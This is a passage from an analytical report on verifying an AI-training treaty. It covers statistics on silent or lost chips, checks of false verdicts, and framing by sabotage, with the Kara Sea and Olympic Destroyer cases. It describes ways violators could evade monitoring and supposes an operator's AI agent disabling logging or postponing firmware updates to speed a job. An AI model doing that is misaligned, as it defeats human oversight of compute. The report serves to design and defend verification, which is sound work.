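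A violator would find it harder to hide missing chips among permanent losses. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the site would lose about 450 chips a year, or 37 in 30 days. The chance of losing 58 or more in 30 days is below one in 1,000, so a violator could add about 20 chips a month to the losses and stay below that threshold. A yearly threshold set to the same standard would limit the extra losses to about 66 chips a year. At the example site's speed, 66 chips would take more than 14 months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

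But 0.45 percent of 1,056 chips is about five replacements a year, which is little evidence to base a treaty rule on. If the true rate were twice as high, an honest site would fail the test every year. An operator could also exaggerate its losses while the parties were measuring the normal rate, to make it easier to hide chips later.

### Why clusters matter more than the total

A large training run needs chips that exchange data quickly. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, communication delays are seven times as long between racks as within one, and 30 times as long between buildings. A violator would therefore prefer to use neighbouring servers, which would stop reporting together, whereas independent failures would be scattered around the site.

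If the example site is divided into 98 blocks of about 128 servers (roughly 1,000 chips) each, 47 incidents a day across the site average about half an incident per block. By the same Poisson calculation, six servers in the same block, anywhere on the site, would go silent on the same day by chance about once in two and a half years. That is about as unlikely as 70 going silent across the whole site in a day. To avoid this test, a violator would have to scatter the chips and accept slower training, or collect them slowly and risk failing the test for permanent losses.

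Innocent failures cluster as well, often in the same machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though some of these exclusions were precautions rather than confirmed faults. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and the BlueLM engineers found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. It is therefore less suspicious when a server with a long repair history stops reporting than when a group of healthy servers stop together.

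A bad software update can silence many healthy machines at once. In Salpekar and colleagues' log, faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections rose from negligible to 18 percent of interruptions, partly because a firmware bug locked storage drives into read-only mode. Such failures should follow the software version rather than the layout of the network. If only a tenth of the servers had received an update, and nearly all the silent servers were in that tenth, the update would be the likely cause. Chips at other sites, including those of rival states, should also fail after installing it.

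A violator could still use a real software fault as cover for disconnecting a block of healthy servers at the same time. The secretariat can make this harder by requiring operators to test each update on a few servers in every block first. A bad update would then cause scattered failures, so a whole block that stopped reporting would stand out.

### What to assume in the meantime

The tests show when it is unusual for a chip to stop reporting, but the treaty also needs a rule for cases that nobody has explained. Four possible rules divide the burden of proof differently.

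| Default rule | Who has to prove what | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed fault | The secretariat must show that someone misused the chip | Disconnect working chips and report them as broken |
| Presumed violation | The owner must show that the chip failed innocently | Cause a rival's chips to fail, or block an update they need |
| Allowance with a repair deadline | The owner must account for chips that exceed the allowance or miss the deadline | Stay just inside the allowance and swap chips before each deadline |
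| No assurance, no operation | The owner must restore monitoring or show that the chip is off | Finish a prohibited run before complying, or cause outages that take a rival's chips out of use |

Presuming a violation whenever a chip stops reporting would produce about 17,000 accusations a year at the example site alone. Many honest owners would also struggle to prove their innocence. Lablup checked 751 measurements for warning signs before ten accelerator failures and found none that was consistently distinctive across failure types. Presuming a fault would instead require the secretariat to prove misuse of a chip that no longer sends it any evidence.

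An allowance avoids both extremes, but the parties have to limit the number of silent chips and the length of their silence together. At the example site's speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for 29 days. An allowance of 1,000 silent chips with a 30-day deadline would therefore leave room for an entire prohibited run. A seven-day deadline would cut that to about a quarter of the limit, but an operator could rotate new chips into the silent group each week, so the treaty would also need to cap total silent chip-days.

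The faster honest operators restore their chips, the lower that cap can be. If 376 chips stop reporting each day and stay silent for a day on average, the site accumulates 29,000 silent chip-days in about 11 weeks. If they return after three hours on average, it takes about 20 months. Lablup's median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, but these figures measure how long a training job stopped, and the failed machine may take longer to return.

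Operators can usually find the cause quickly. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately introduced about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. Tracing numerical errors, however, took them several hours to several days. A one-day deadline for an initial explanation, with extensions for difficult cases, would be realistic. The secretariat would need to check the explanation against evidence that the operator doesn't control.

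### "No assurance, no operation" in the MIRI draft

Article VII(3) of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch off hardware for which the technical body lacks sufficient assurance. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then continually verify that it stays off. Nobody has to decide whether the owner cheated, and the technical body can act without waiting for the executive council. The draft also mentions mechanisms that would let the council disable chips remotely, but since the council decides by consensus, a member could veto their use against its own chips.

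Under this rule, an honest owner loses almost nothing if the chip has really died, but a lot if the chip works and only the reporting has failed. Without a grace period, an expired certificate or an outage at the secretariat could idle an entire site. Chips affected by a fault on the secretariat's side should therefore get time to reconnect and deliver their stored logs. Article VII(3) sets no such period and doesn't define "sufficient assurance", so the technical body would have wide discretion. Shutting down a whole site during an inquiry is a larger step, and the case for it depends on how fast a violator could finish the prohibited work.

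The requirement to verify non-operation is essential because a chip that stops reporting could be off or running in secret. A building's power meter would probably not reveal one active chip among 100,000. Inspectors would probably have to see the operator unplug the chip, then seal it or keep it on camera.

This rule can work alongside an allowance. A silent chip would stay out of use until it could attest again, but its owner would still be presumed innocent. The secretariat would decide how urgently to investigate based on how many chips were silent, for how long, and how they were clustered.

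### Power logs and verified disposal

Aarne and Petrie propose that each chip keep a log of when it switches on and off, and that its owner explain any periods without power during an inspection. This would make it harder to secretly switch a chip off to tamper with it. The secretariat could compare the log with repair records and with the history of other chips in the same server. If the log shows that a chip lost power while its seven neighbours kept running, the owner would need to give a specific explanation. The log helps little if the chip never comes back, because the inspectors may be unable to read it.

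Aarne and Petrie suggest disposing of failed chips verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. The MIRI draft is stricter. Under Article V(7), a broken or retired chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage and resell parts without permission. This removes the advantage of calling a working chip broken, since the owner still has to present it. The draft also requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. At the replacement rate above, about 110 chips would fail permanently at the example site between updates, so the secretariat would need separate notice of each failure.

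Inspectors would have difficulty confirming that the object handed over is the registered chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first and then running a cryptographic identity check, but a dead chip can't complete the second step. They describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that was already gone. Under a treaty, a violator could offer a similar replica for destruction and keep the real chip. To detect this, inspectors would need a record, made while the chip still worked, of physical features that are hard to copy.

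### Chips declared lost in transit

A chip packed for shipment can't respond to remote checks, so missed reports are normal in transit and a theft may go unnoticed for days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they are difficult to distinguish from other computers at a distance. Most safeguards therefore have to apply before and during shipment. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for planned transfers, and lets inspectors observe them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video surveillance throughout the trip, followed by inspections in which the operator must produce a random sample of the chips listed at a site.

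If a chip still disappears, someone has to be held responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip, and would hold the latest holder responsible for a diversion. This gives shippers and warehouses a reason to guard their cargo. The record doesn't show whether the holder was a victim or an accomplice, so a treaty would still need to count each state's losses over time.

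For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose testing whether chips are where their owners say. Officials would pick chips at random and require the owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A missed deadline would trigger an investigation. A treaty could apply the same deadline to chips that owners describe as broken or in storage, which would leave owners little time to bring them back from a secret site.

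Aarne and Petrie would also stop renewing the licences that lost chips need to keep working. The longer each licence lasts, the more computation a thief can do before it expires. If licences lasted 90 days, about 320 chips stolen just after renewal could reach 10^24 FLOP before they expired. With weekly licences, it would take about 4,100 chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a licence is measured in the chip's operating cycles instead of clock time, a thief could leave the chip idle and use the remaining cycles later. A thief who broke the secure enclosure could perhaps run the chips without a licence.

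## Checking whether a reported violation is real

When a chip is still working but signs a noncompliant verdict, the technical secretariat has to find out why. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, notes that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was evasion, a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a mistake in the checking software. As with silent chips, excusing every mismatch would weaken deterrence, but punishing every one would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the system's typical false alarms through testing and to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps.

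### How a working chip reaches a wrong verdict

Silent data corruption is the hardest error to notice because the processor produces a wrong result with no sign of a fault. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a defective processor at Meta that made mistakes when raising numbers to a power, but only for certain values. No logs or health data from the machines running the affected application pointed to the problem. A guarantee processor with a similar defect could pass its routine self-tests and still miscount a particular workload.

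Such defects are rare, but a large data center can still contain many defective chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 processors causes silent corruption, and treats its figures from Google's fleet as a lower bound. At that rate, about 100 of the example site's 100,000 guarantee processors would be defective, though many of the defects might never affect a verdict.

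*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-center GPU. About 25,000 of the simulated cases silently corrupted results, and 28,000 triggered an error or hung the program. Roughly half of the corrupted values became zero, and nearly all the rest were valid but wrong numbers. Flipped bits were less common in high-order positions, where they change a number most. If FLOP counters fail in the same way, a fault is more likely to reset a count to zero or shift it slightly than to turn 10^21 into 10^24. Silent corruption is therefore a better explanation for a count just over the limit than for one far above it.

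A firmware bug, such as one that counts some operations twice after a restart, can affect a whole site at once. A wrong limit in the rule file, which contains the rules the guarantee processor enforces, can do the same. If the file sets the limit at 10^23 FLOP and the treaty sets it at 10^24, every chip will measure an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP correctly and still report a violation. The secretariat can catch this error by comparing the file with the treaty text, so it should do that first.

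Permitted work can also resemble forbidden work. For example, the power draw of a physics simulation spread over thousands of chips may pulse as it does during AI training.

Accounting errors can spread through the merged FLOP logs, but the worst of them can be caught by checking entries against the chip's peak speed. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. Any log entry that credits one H100 with more than that in a day must be wrong, and guarantee processors could reject such entries automatically.

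### Asking the chips again

The least intrusive check is to have the guarantee processor recalculate the verdict from the stored log, which reveals nothing new about the workload. The processor has to use that log rather than measure current work, or a violator could pass by stopping training. A different result suggests that a temporary disturbance affected the original verdict, but an unchanged result rules out little beyond that, because a lasting error would probably recur.

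The secretariat can then compare neighbouring chips. Chips on the same training job usually do similar amounts of work, so if one reports ten times as much as the other seven in its server, it is probably faulty. If all eight report similar amounts, separate defects are an unlikely cause, because at 1,000 defects per million chips, both chips in a pair would be defective only about once in a million pairs. The comparison shows the secretariat which chips work together and how the operator divided the job. It can't expose a bug in firmware that all eight run. The secretariat should also compare each chip's count of its own operations, because the merged totals may contain the same false entry.

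A second guarantee processor made by the other bloc would remove more of these shared causes. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors that follow the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. If both report a violation, a defect or backdoor in only one of them can't be the cause. States outside both blocs could trust the result too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. The second processor reveals no more to the secretariat than the first, but the host must let a rival's hardware handle its data.

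The two-processor check has to be in place before the dispute. Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details open, and the design still needs an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps made of nested casings from different blocs. Both processors would also repeat any error in their shared specification or rule file. If they disagree, the outputs alone don't show which is wrong. Tung and colleagues note that two copies of a computation can detect silent corruption, but correcting it takes three. The third processor would need a maker acceptable to both blocs. If the device locked immediately, the disagreement would become a loss of attestation, so the device should record both answers first.

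### Power and network records

Records made outside the chip don't depend on its guarantee processor. The building's power meter can disprove some verdicts. The example site would have to run at full load for about seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, so if it drew little more than idle power all week, a report that it passed the limit that week is wrong. The meter shows when the site is busy but is much less useful for telling one demanding workload from another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to classify workloads from power use alone when a state is trying to disguise them. Even Kimpson's more precise current monitor could only show that work was undeclared.

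Network records can be more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every data link between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give the host a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the host can confirm that only hashes are sent. The device also rewrites unused fields in the traffic and evens out its timing, to stop the host from hiding messages in either.

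The hashes prevent the host from fabricating innocent records after the alarm. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the host must supply data that match them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, provided each check works. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1 percent of its records.

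Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host of a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. So far they have only a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

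The taps also don't record traffic between chips inside the cluster, where most of a training run's communication takes place, so they are better at detecting results leaving the cluster than the training itself. A host could still hide data in the small random variations of an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

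### Re-running a sample of the work

The most informative remote check is to repeat some of the recorded computation on separate hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called for doing this in a data center that both sides trust, which it described as hard to achieve. Cankaya's working paper tries to avoid that requirement by placing three small clusters in an isolated room inside the host's data center. The clusters would use different hardware and software, with one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would receive the same data, repeat the same work and release a result only if all three results match.

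Each party could run the heavy computing on ordinary AI chips controlled by a much simpler device that the party trusts. The simple device gives the AI chips the inputs but not the output that the host originally recorded. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives that output.

Cankaya describes three ways the check can fail. If the host can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the host may have lied about the workload or its settings, or the setup may have a technical problem. If the three clusters give different results, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate the discrepancy.

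The second of these outcomes could easily happen by accident. AI chips round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. Verifiers could tolerate small differences, but the tolerance would act as another alarm threshold. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that a fault in the checker can cause a false alarm even when the arithmetic is exact. Cankaya instead proposes that the host record everything that affects rounding, including the chip model, software versions, how the work was split and how many requests ran together. Cankaya has reproduced the exact rounding of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in software, but reports no test of the complete system.

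Training runs are too long to repeat in full. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides a model into blocks of layers and commits to hashes of the data passing between them. A verifier can then recompute only the layers and training steps it chooses.

The secretariat can also use an alarm to decide which records to check. If 1,000 of the example site's chips trained secretly and the host covered this with false records, about 1 percent of the site's records would be false, and the secretariat would need 300 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If it checked only the flagged chips' records, and half of those were false, five checks would give a 97 percent chance.

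Re-running work can also clear a host without identifying the fault. At the example site's speed, 1,000 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations in a day. If the samples show that declared, permitted work used 90 percent of that capacity, at most 3.5 × 10^21 operations remain unexplained. That is below the MIRI draft's approval level of 10^22, although the total from three such days would exceed it.

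The host exposes more in this check than in any other remote check, because its models and customer data enter machines that its rival supplied. In a dispute, the room's output could be limited to the hashes of noncompliant data. Even so, a rival's cluster could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so Cankaya would cap the number of such disagreements. The check also covers only recorded work, so a host could try to run prohibited work that leaves no record.

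### Combining the results

The secretariat can weigh each result by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that result if the violation is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the host is innocent. A ratio above one makes a violation more likely, and a ratio below one makes it less likely. If the checks are independent, the secretariat multiplies the ratios:

odds after the checks = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

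In the earlier example with 20 false alarms a year, an alarm has an 8 percent chance of being real, so the odds that it is real are 1.8 to 20, or 0.09. The percentages for the three checks below are invented to show the method, since nobody has measured them for a treaty system.

| Result | Chance if violation is real | Chance if host is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a violation afterwards |
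|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored log gives the same verdict | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 13% |
| Flagged chips exchanged unusually large amounts of data | 90% | 10% | 9 | 57% |
| Re-run sample matches the declared, permitted work | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 7% |

Repeating the verdict changes the chance of a violation little, because most innocent errors would repeat too. The network records make a violation more likely than not, but the re-run, in which the sample matched, lowers the chance to below its starting value. If the sample had not matched, the last ratio would have been 19 and the chance of a violation 96 percent.

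Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence when two checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose each chip detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly reports 1 percent of innocent work. One noncompliant verdict has a ratio of 90, and two independent ones would have a combined ratio of 8,100. But if half of the false reports come from a rule file that both chips use, an innocent host will receive two false reports about 0.5 percent of the time, and the combined ratio is only about 160. Adding more chips that use the same file can't raise the ratio above 200, because an error in the file would affect all of them.

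The secretariat needs to know what each check shares with the original verdict. Neighbouring chips share firmware and rules, and paired processors share a specification. Even the strongest evidence from power meters and re-runs can't reveal a mistaken limit if everyone applies it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Taps and sensors may also both rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could corrupt both results.

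### The Kara Sea alarm

In 1997 the United States suspected Russia of a nuclear test, but independent data eventually cleared Russia. On 16 August seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of earlier Soviet tests. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that satellite photographs had shown what looked like test preparations there, and that the tremor came close to 5 a.m., consistent with the punctual timing of past tests. Two days later the CIA issued an alert describing a probable nuclear test, and American diplomats soon demanded an explanation from Russia.

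The alert gave the wrong location. About an hour after the event, an international data center in Virginia had placed it at sea. But a committee led by the CIA discarded signals from Russian and Swedish stations, which it considered poorly calibrated, and concluded that the event might have been at the test site. The alert then omitted this uncertainty and mistakenly listed the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test.

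The nearest station in the test ban treaty's network was down for repairs when a seismic event occurred near Novaya Zemlya in August 1997. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, 1997) describes how Norwegian scientists used data from stations outside the network to place the event in the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the nuclear test site. They also found a smaller tremor from the same place four hours later. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) explains that aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but those of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect.

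Richards and Kim also used a Finnish station that had recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Earthquakes and explosions both send out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. In 1997 the gap was about eight seconds longer than in 1990, so the event could not have been at the test site. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* reached the same conclusion partly from the same station's data, so the two analyses were not fully independent. Richards and Kim considered the relative strength of the two waves typical of an earthquake, but Ringdal considered it inconclusive.

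The preparations at the test site, which had seemed to confirm the seismic alarm, deserved a likelihood ratio much closer to one, because Russia was carrying out other weapons experiments there and such activity was likely whether or not it had tested a bomb. The seismic event's location was far stronger evidence against a test. A secret test under some 400 metres of water would have required a large drilling operation, and the CIA found no sign of one.

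American officials were slow to accept this. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), issued on 4 November, concluded that the event "was not nuclear" but left open whether it was an earthquake or another kind of explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that many respected seismologists already considered it an earthquake. *Comparison of location procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2002) later used data from 23 stations to show that the source was at least 10 kilometres deep, which ruled out an underwater explosion. The United States had not needed to settle the cause of the tremor to clear Russia of a nuclear test.

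## Testing for sabotage meant to frame a state

Nobody caused the Kara Sea alarm on purpose, but under an AI treaty, someone might trigger a false alarm by tampering with chips so that a compliant state appears to have broken the rules. Sabotage like this is harder to rule out than a fault because the saboteur can choose what evidence to leave for investigators.

### Who gains from a false alarm

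A rival might frame a state to create a pretext for acting against it. The MIRI draft allows responses up to military action against the hardware, so a false alarm could give the rival cover for an attack it already wanted to make. It could also justify inspecting a site that holds many secrets, or a pause that idles a competitor's chips.

A third state might want the treaty to fail. A series of alarms that inspectors couldn't explain would make members doubt the hardware, even if no one was punished. An insider might act out of a grudge, for money or to cover up a theft of chips. A company might want a competitor's data center switched off for a few weeks.

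The inspected state also has a motive to stage alarms against itself. If inspectors find several apparent cases of sabotage at its sites, they will more readily blame sabotage when the state really cheats. Inspectors can therefore rule out few suspects by considering motive.

### Silent chips and false reports

A saboteur can either make chips stop reporting or make them appear to report a violation. Stopping the reports takes much less access but supports a weaker accusation.

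| | Chips fall silent | Chips appear to report a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to disturb the enclosure, its power, its network link or its updates | The signing key, control over the measurement or its rules, or the ability to run prohibited work on the host's machines |
| Who might have it | Technicians, contractors, guards and some outsiders | Chip makers, a few senior engineers and intelligence services |
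| What the alarm suggests | Possible tampering or hidden use | A breach of a particular limit |
| What is hard to fake | A believable secret use for the chips | Matching power use, network records and logs on neighbouring chips |

If an intruder runs prohibited work on the host's machines, the chip's verdict is correct, but the state did not order the violation. The treaty would need to define how far a state is responsible for what intruders do on its systems.

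Adding hardware to catch one kind of sabotage can make another kind easier. Petrie and Aarne warn that if guarantee processors from different manufacturers check one another, a single compromised processor could sabotage the chip. If the device locks whenever two processors disagree, either manufacturer could lock it by making its own processor disagree.

### How the enclosure creates an opening

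An enclosure that erases its keys when disturbed responds the same way whether the host, a rival's agent or a careless repair worker disturbed it, so anyone who can disturb it can silence the chip. In the stricter version, which blows fuses on the chip, a saboteur also destroys expensive hardware. Larger enclosures increase the potential damage, since disturbing one that surrounded a whole rack of 72 accelerators would silence all 72.

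Petrie and colleagues address the most dangerous form of this weakness by requiring the tamper response to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A saboteur would then have to reach the enclosures physically. Without this separation, one software intrusion might erase the keys of all 100,000 chips at the example site.

The requirement doesn't cover other ways to disable a chip remotely, such as interfering with the network, power supply or firmware updates it needs to keep running. Separation also doesn't protect against someone who altered the enclosure before delivery. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all relevant parties to be satisfied with how the supply chain is secured and monitored.

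Sensitive enclosures also go off by accident. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that an intruder can't defeat the system by disabling one part. But one faulty sensor could then silence the chip. If each enclosure held one chip and 20 sensors, and each sensor misfired once in 1,000 years on average, the example site would lose about 2,000 chips a year to misfires. A saboteur could hide a few more among the five or six lost each day. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses but make it easier for a real intruder to avoid triggering the response.

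A simpler choice is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that it has been opened but doesn't erase anything. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying how chips were used, provided that tampering with many of them would be noticed. They would add a tamper response where the treaty also has to prevent future misuse. Damaging a tamper-evident casing leaves a mark without stopping the reports, but someone who gets inside may be able to copy the key. Choosing this enclosure would therefore reduce the risk that sabotage stops chips from reporting, but increase the risk of forged verdicts.

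### Forged verdicts

In 2025 researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat the attestation on several commercial server processors. Anyone who stole a chip's attestation key could sign any verdict as if the chip had produced it.

Some forgeries would not need the chip's private key. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each chip shares a temporary key with every chip that receives its data. An attacker who took over one recipient could send false data in the original sender's name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a record of past messages, which would later expose the false ones.

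Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in practice. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, and they are withholding their methods. If a treaty chip used a vulnerable signature scheme, a saboteur might be able to forge a signed violation report without going near the chip, and a violator might be able to forge one showing compliance.

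The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Petrie and Aarne already prefer quantum-secure signatures for the guarantee processor. The drafters would still need a way to replace an algorithm that fails. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators of national security systems to build in this ability. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. That could include chips with the signature algorithm fixed in their circuits.

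An accused state could claim that someone forged the signature, and investigators might be unable to disprove this from the signature alone. They could check the chip's stored log for the disputed verdict. A verdict forged elsewhere should have no matching entry, although a violator who had broken into the chip might have deleted a genuine entry.

### The operator's own AI agents

A data center's AI agents could tamper with monitoring even if nobody told them to. An agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so it might take a broad instruction as permission for something its operator never intended.

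At a treaty site, an AI agent trying to speed up a job might disable a logging service or postpone a firmware update. The secretariat would see missing reports and altered settings, much as it would if the operator were cheating. Agents that work only through software can't open an enclosure, and a separate guarantee processor should be harder for them to change than ordinary monitoring software.

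Investigators shouldn't rely on an AI agent's account, which could be wrong. They would need records of the instructions the agent received and the commands it ran, stored where the agent can't edit them, which could show whether an employee asked for the change. But a guilty operator could give an agent a vague instruction and blame the agent for the result, so the treaty should hold operators responsible for restoring monitoring whatever the agent's motive. The lack of an order would matter mainly when the council decides whether to treat the case as deliberate cheating.

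### The Olympic Destroyer disguise

The best-documented recent frame-up was a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' computer systems and shut down display monitors shortly before the opening ceremony, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Some security companies noticed that the malware resembled the work of Chinese hackers and of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

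*The devil's in the Rich header*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains how Kaspersky's analysts tested the malware's link to Lazarus. One part of the malware erased files in much the same way as a Lazarus program. The analysts considered this weak evidence, but they also found an exact match in the "Rich header", a little-known list that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file to record how it was built. SecurityWeek reported that this header appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database.

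The fingerprint contradicted the rest of the file. It indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, but the file referred to a software library that did not exist when Microsoft released that version, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. The analysts concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file. They also found a second version of the malware, apparently built less than two hours after the attack, with a genuine header. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

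Kaspersky found the match on 13 February and published its evidence of forgery in March. The evidence discredited the main technical clue against North Korea but did not identify the attackers. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk said in Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* that attribution was "getting impossible".

American prosecutors publicly charged six members of Russia's military intelligence agency in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* says that two of the six allegedly developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that the hackers targeted the Games after Russian athletes were barred from competing under their flag over a doping scandal. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the indictment also accused them of making the code look like the work of Lazarus.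 Britain's cybersecurity agency blamed the same Russian agency with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

Treaty investigators could likewise clear a state without knowing who framed it. They would also have more to compare than the contents of one file. They could check the verdict against power meter readings, network hashes and the logs of neighbouring chips, and a saboteur would have to make all of these agree. But if the saboteur had stopped the chips from reporting, there might be little for the other records to contradict.

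### Evidence for and against a frame-up

Inspectors can compare several kinds of evidence, preferably from records that the host and the secretariat control jointly.

| Evidence | Supports a frame-up | Supports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Custody records | An unexplained gap, or access by someone with no reason to be there | Access only by the operator's trusted staff |
| Joint seals | Damage that the host reported before the alarm | Damage that the host concealed |
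| Cameras | An intruder near the flagged chips | Footage missing only for the relevant hours |
| Timing | An alarm just before a vote that a suspect wants to disrupt | An alarm after an unexplained build-up of staff or equipment |
| Scale | Scattered chips, too few for a useful training run | A connected block large enough for the alleged run |
| Usefulness of the alleged violation | No matching power use, data or saved model | A working model, or signs that staff were preparing to use one |

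It is easy to check whether the scale of an alleged violation is plausible. At the example site's speed, one server with eight chips would take almost ten years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A state would have little reason to risk the treaty for such a slow run, so a report that this server alone had reached the limit would suggest a fault or a frame-up. A report that it had reached the approval level of 10^22 FLOP would be more plausible, because that would take only about five weeks.

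Power records can show whether the alleged work took place. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of an Nvidia B200 at up to 1,200 watts, so 1,000 would draw about 1.2 megawatts. At a site with 100,000 of these chips, that is only 1 percent of the full load, so investigators would probably need records for individual racks. If the racks were idle, someone probably forged the count or the counter failed. Power records can't expose an intruder who actually ran the work.

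The timing of an alarm is easier to misread. If ten days a year are politically sensitive, a random fault has a 2.7 percent chance of falling on one of them. If a saboteur would choose such a day half the time, an alarm caused by a frame-up is about 18 times as likely to fall on one as an alarm caused by a random fault. The parties have to list those days beforehand, or someone will find a suspicious coincidence for almost any date. In the Kara Sea case, the tremor came close to the usual hour of Soviet tests, which helped mislead the CIA.

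Joint seals carry marks from both the host and the secretariat, so neither can replace them alone. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. An intact seal is therefore better evidence against tampering with 1,000 chips than with one. It provides little evidence about changes made before inspectors applied it, but specialists might find those when they examine the chips.

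### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use game theory to study how uncertainty about blame affects potential attackers. They distinguish three errors and give examples from cybersecurity:

- **False alarm:** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch were actually running a test.
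- **Detection failure:** When the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's centrifuges, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.
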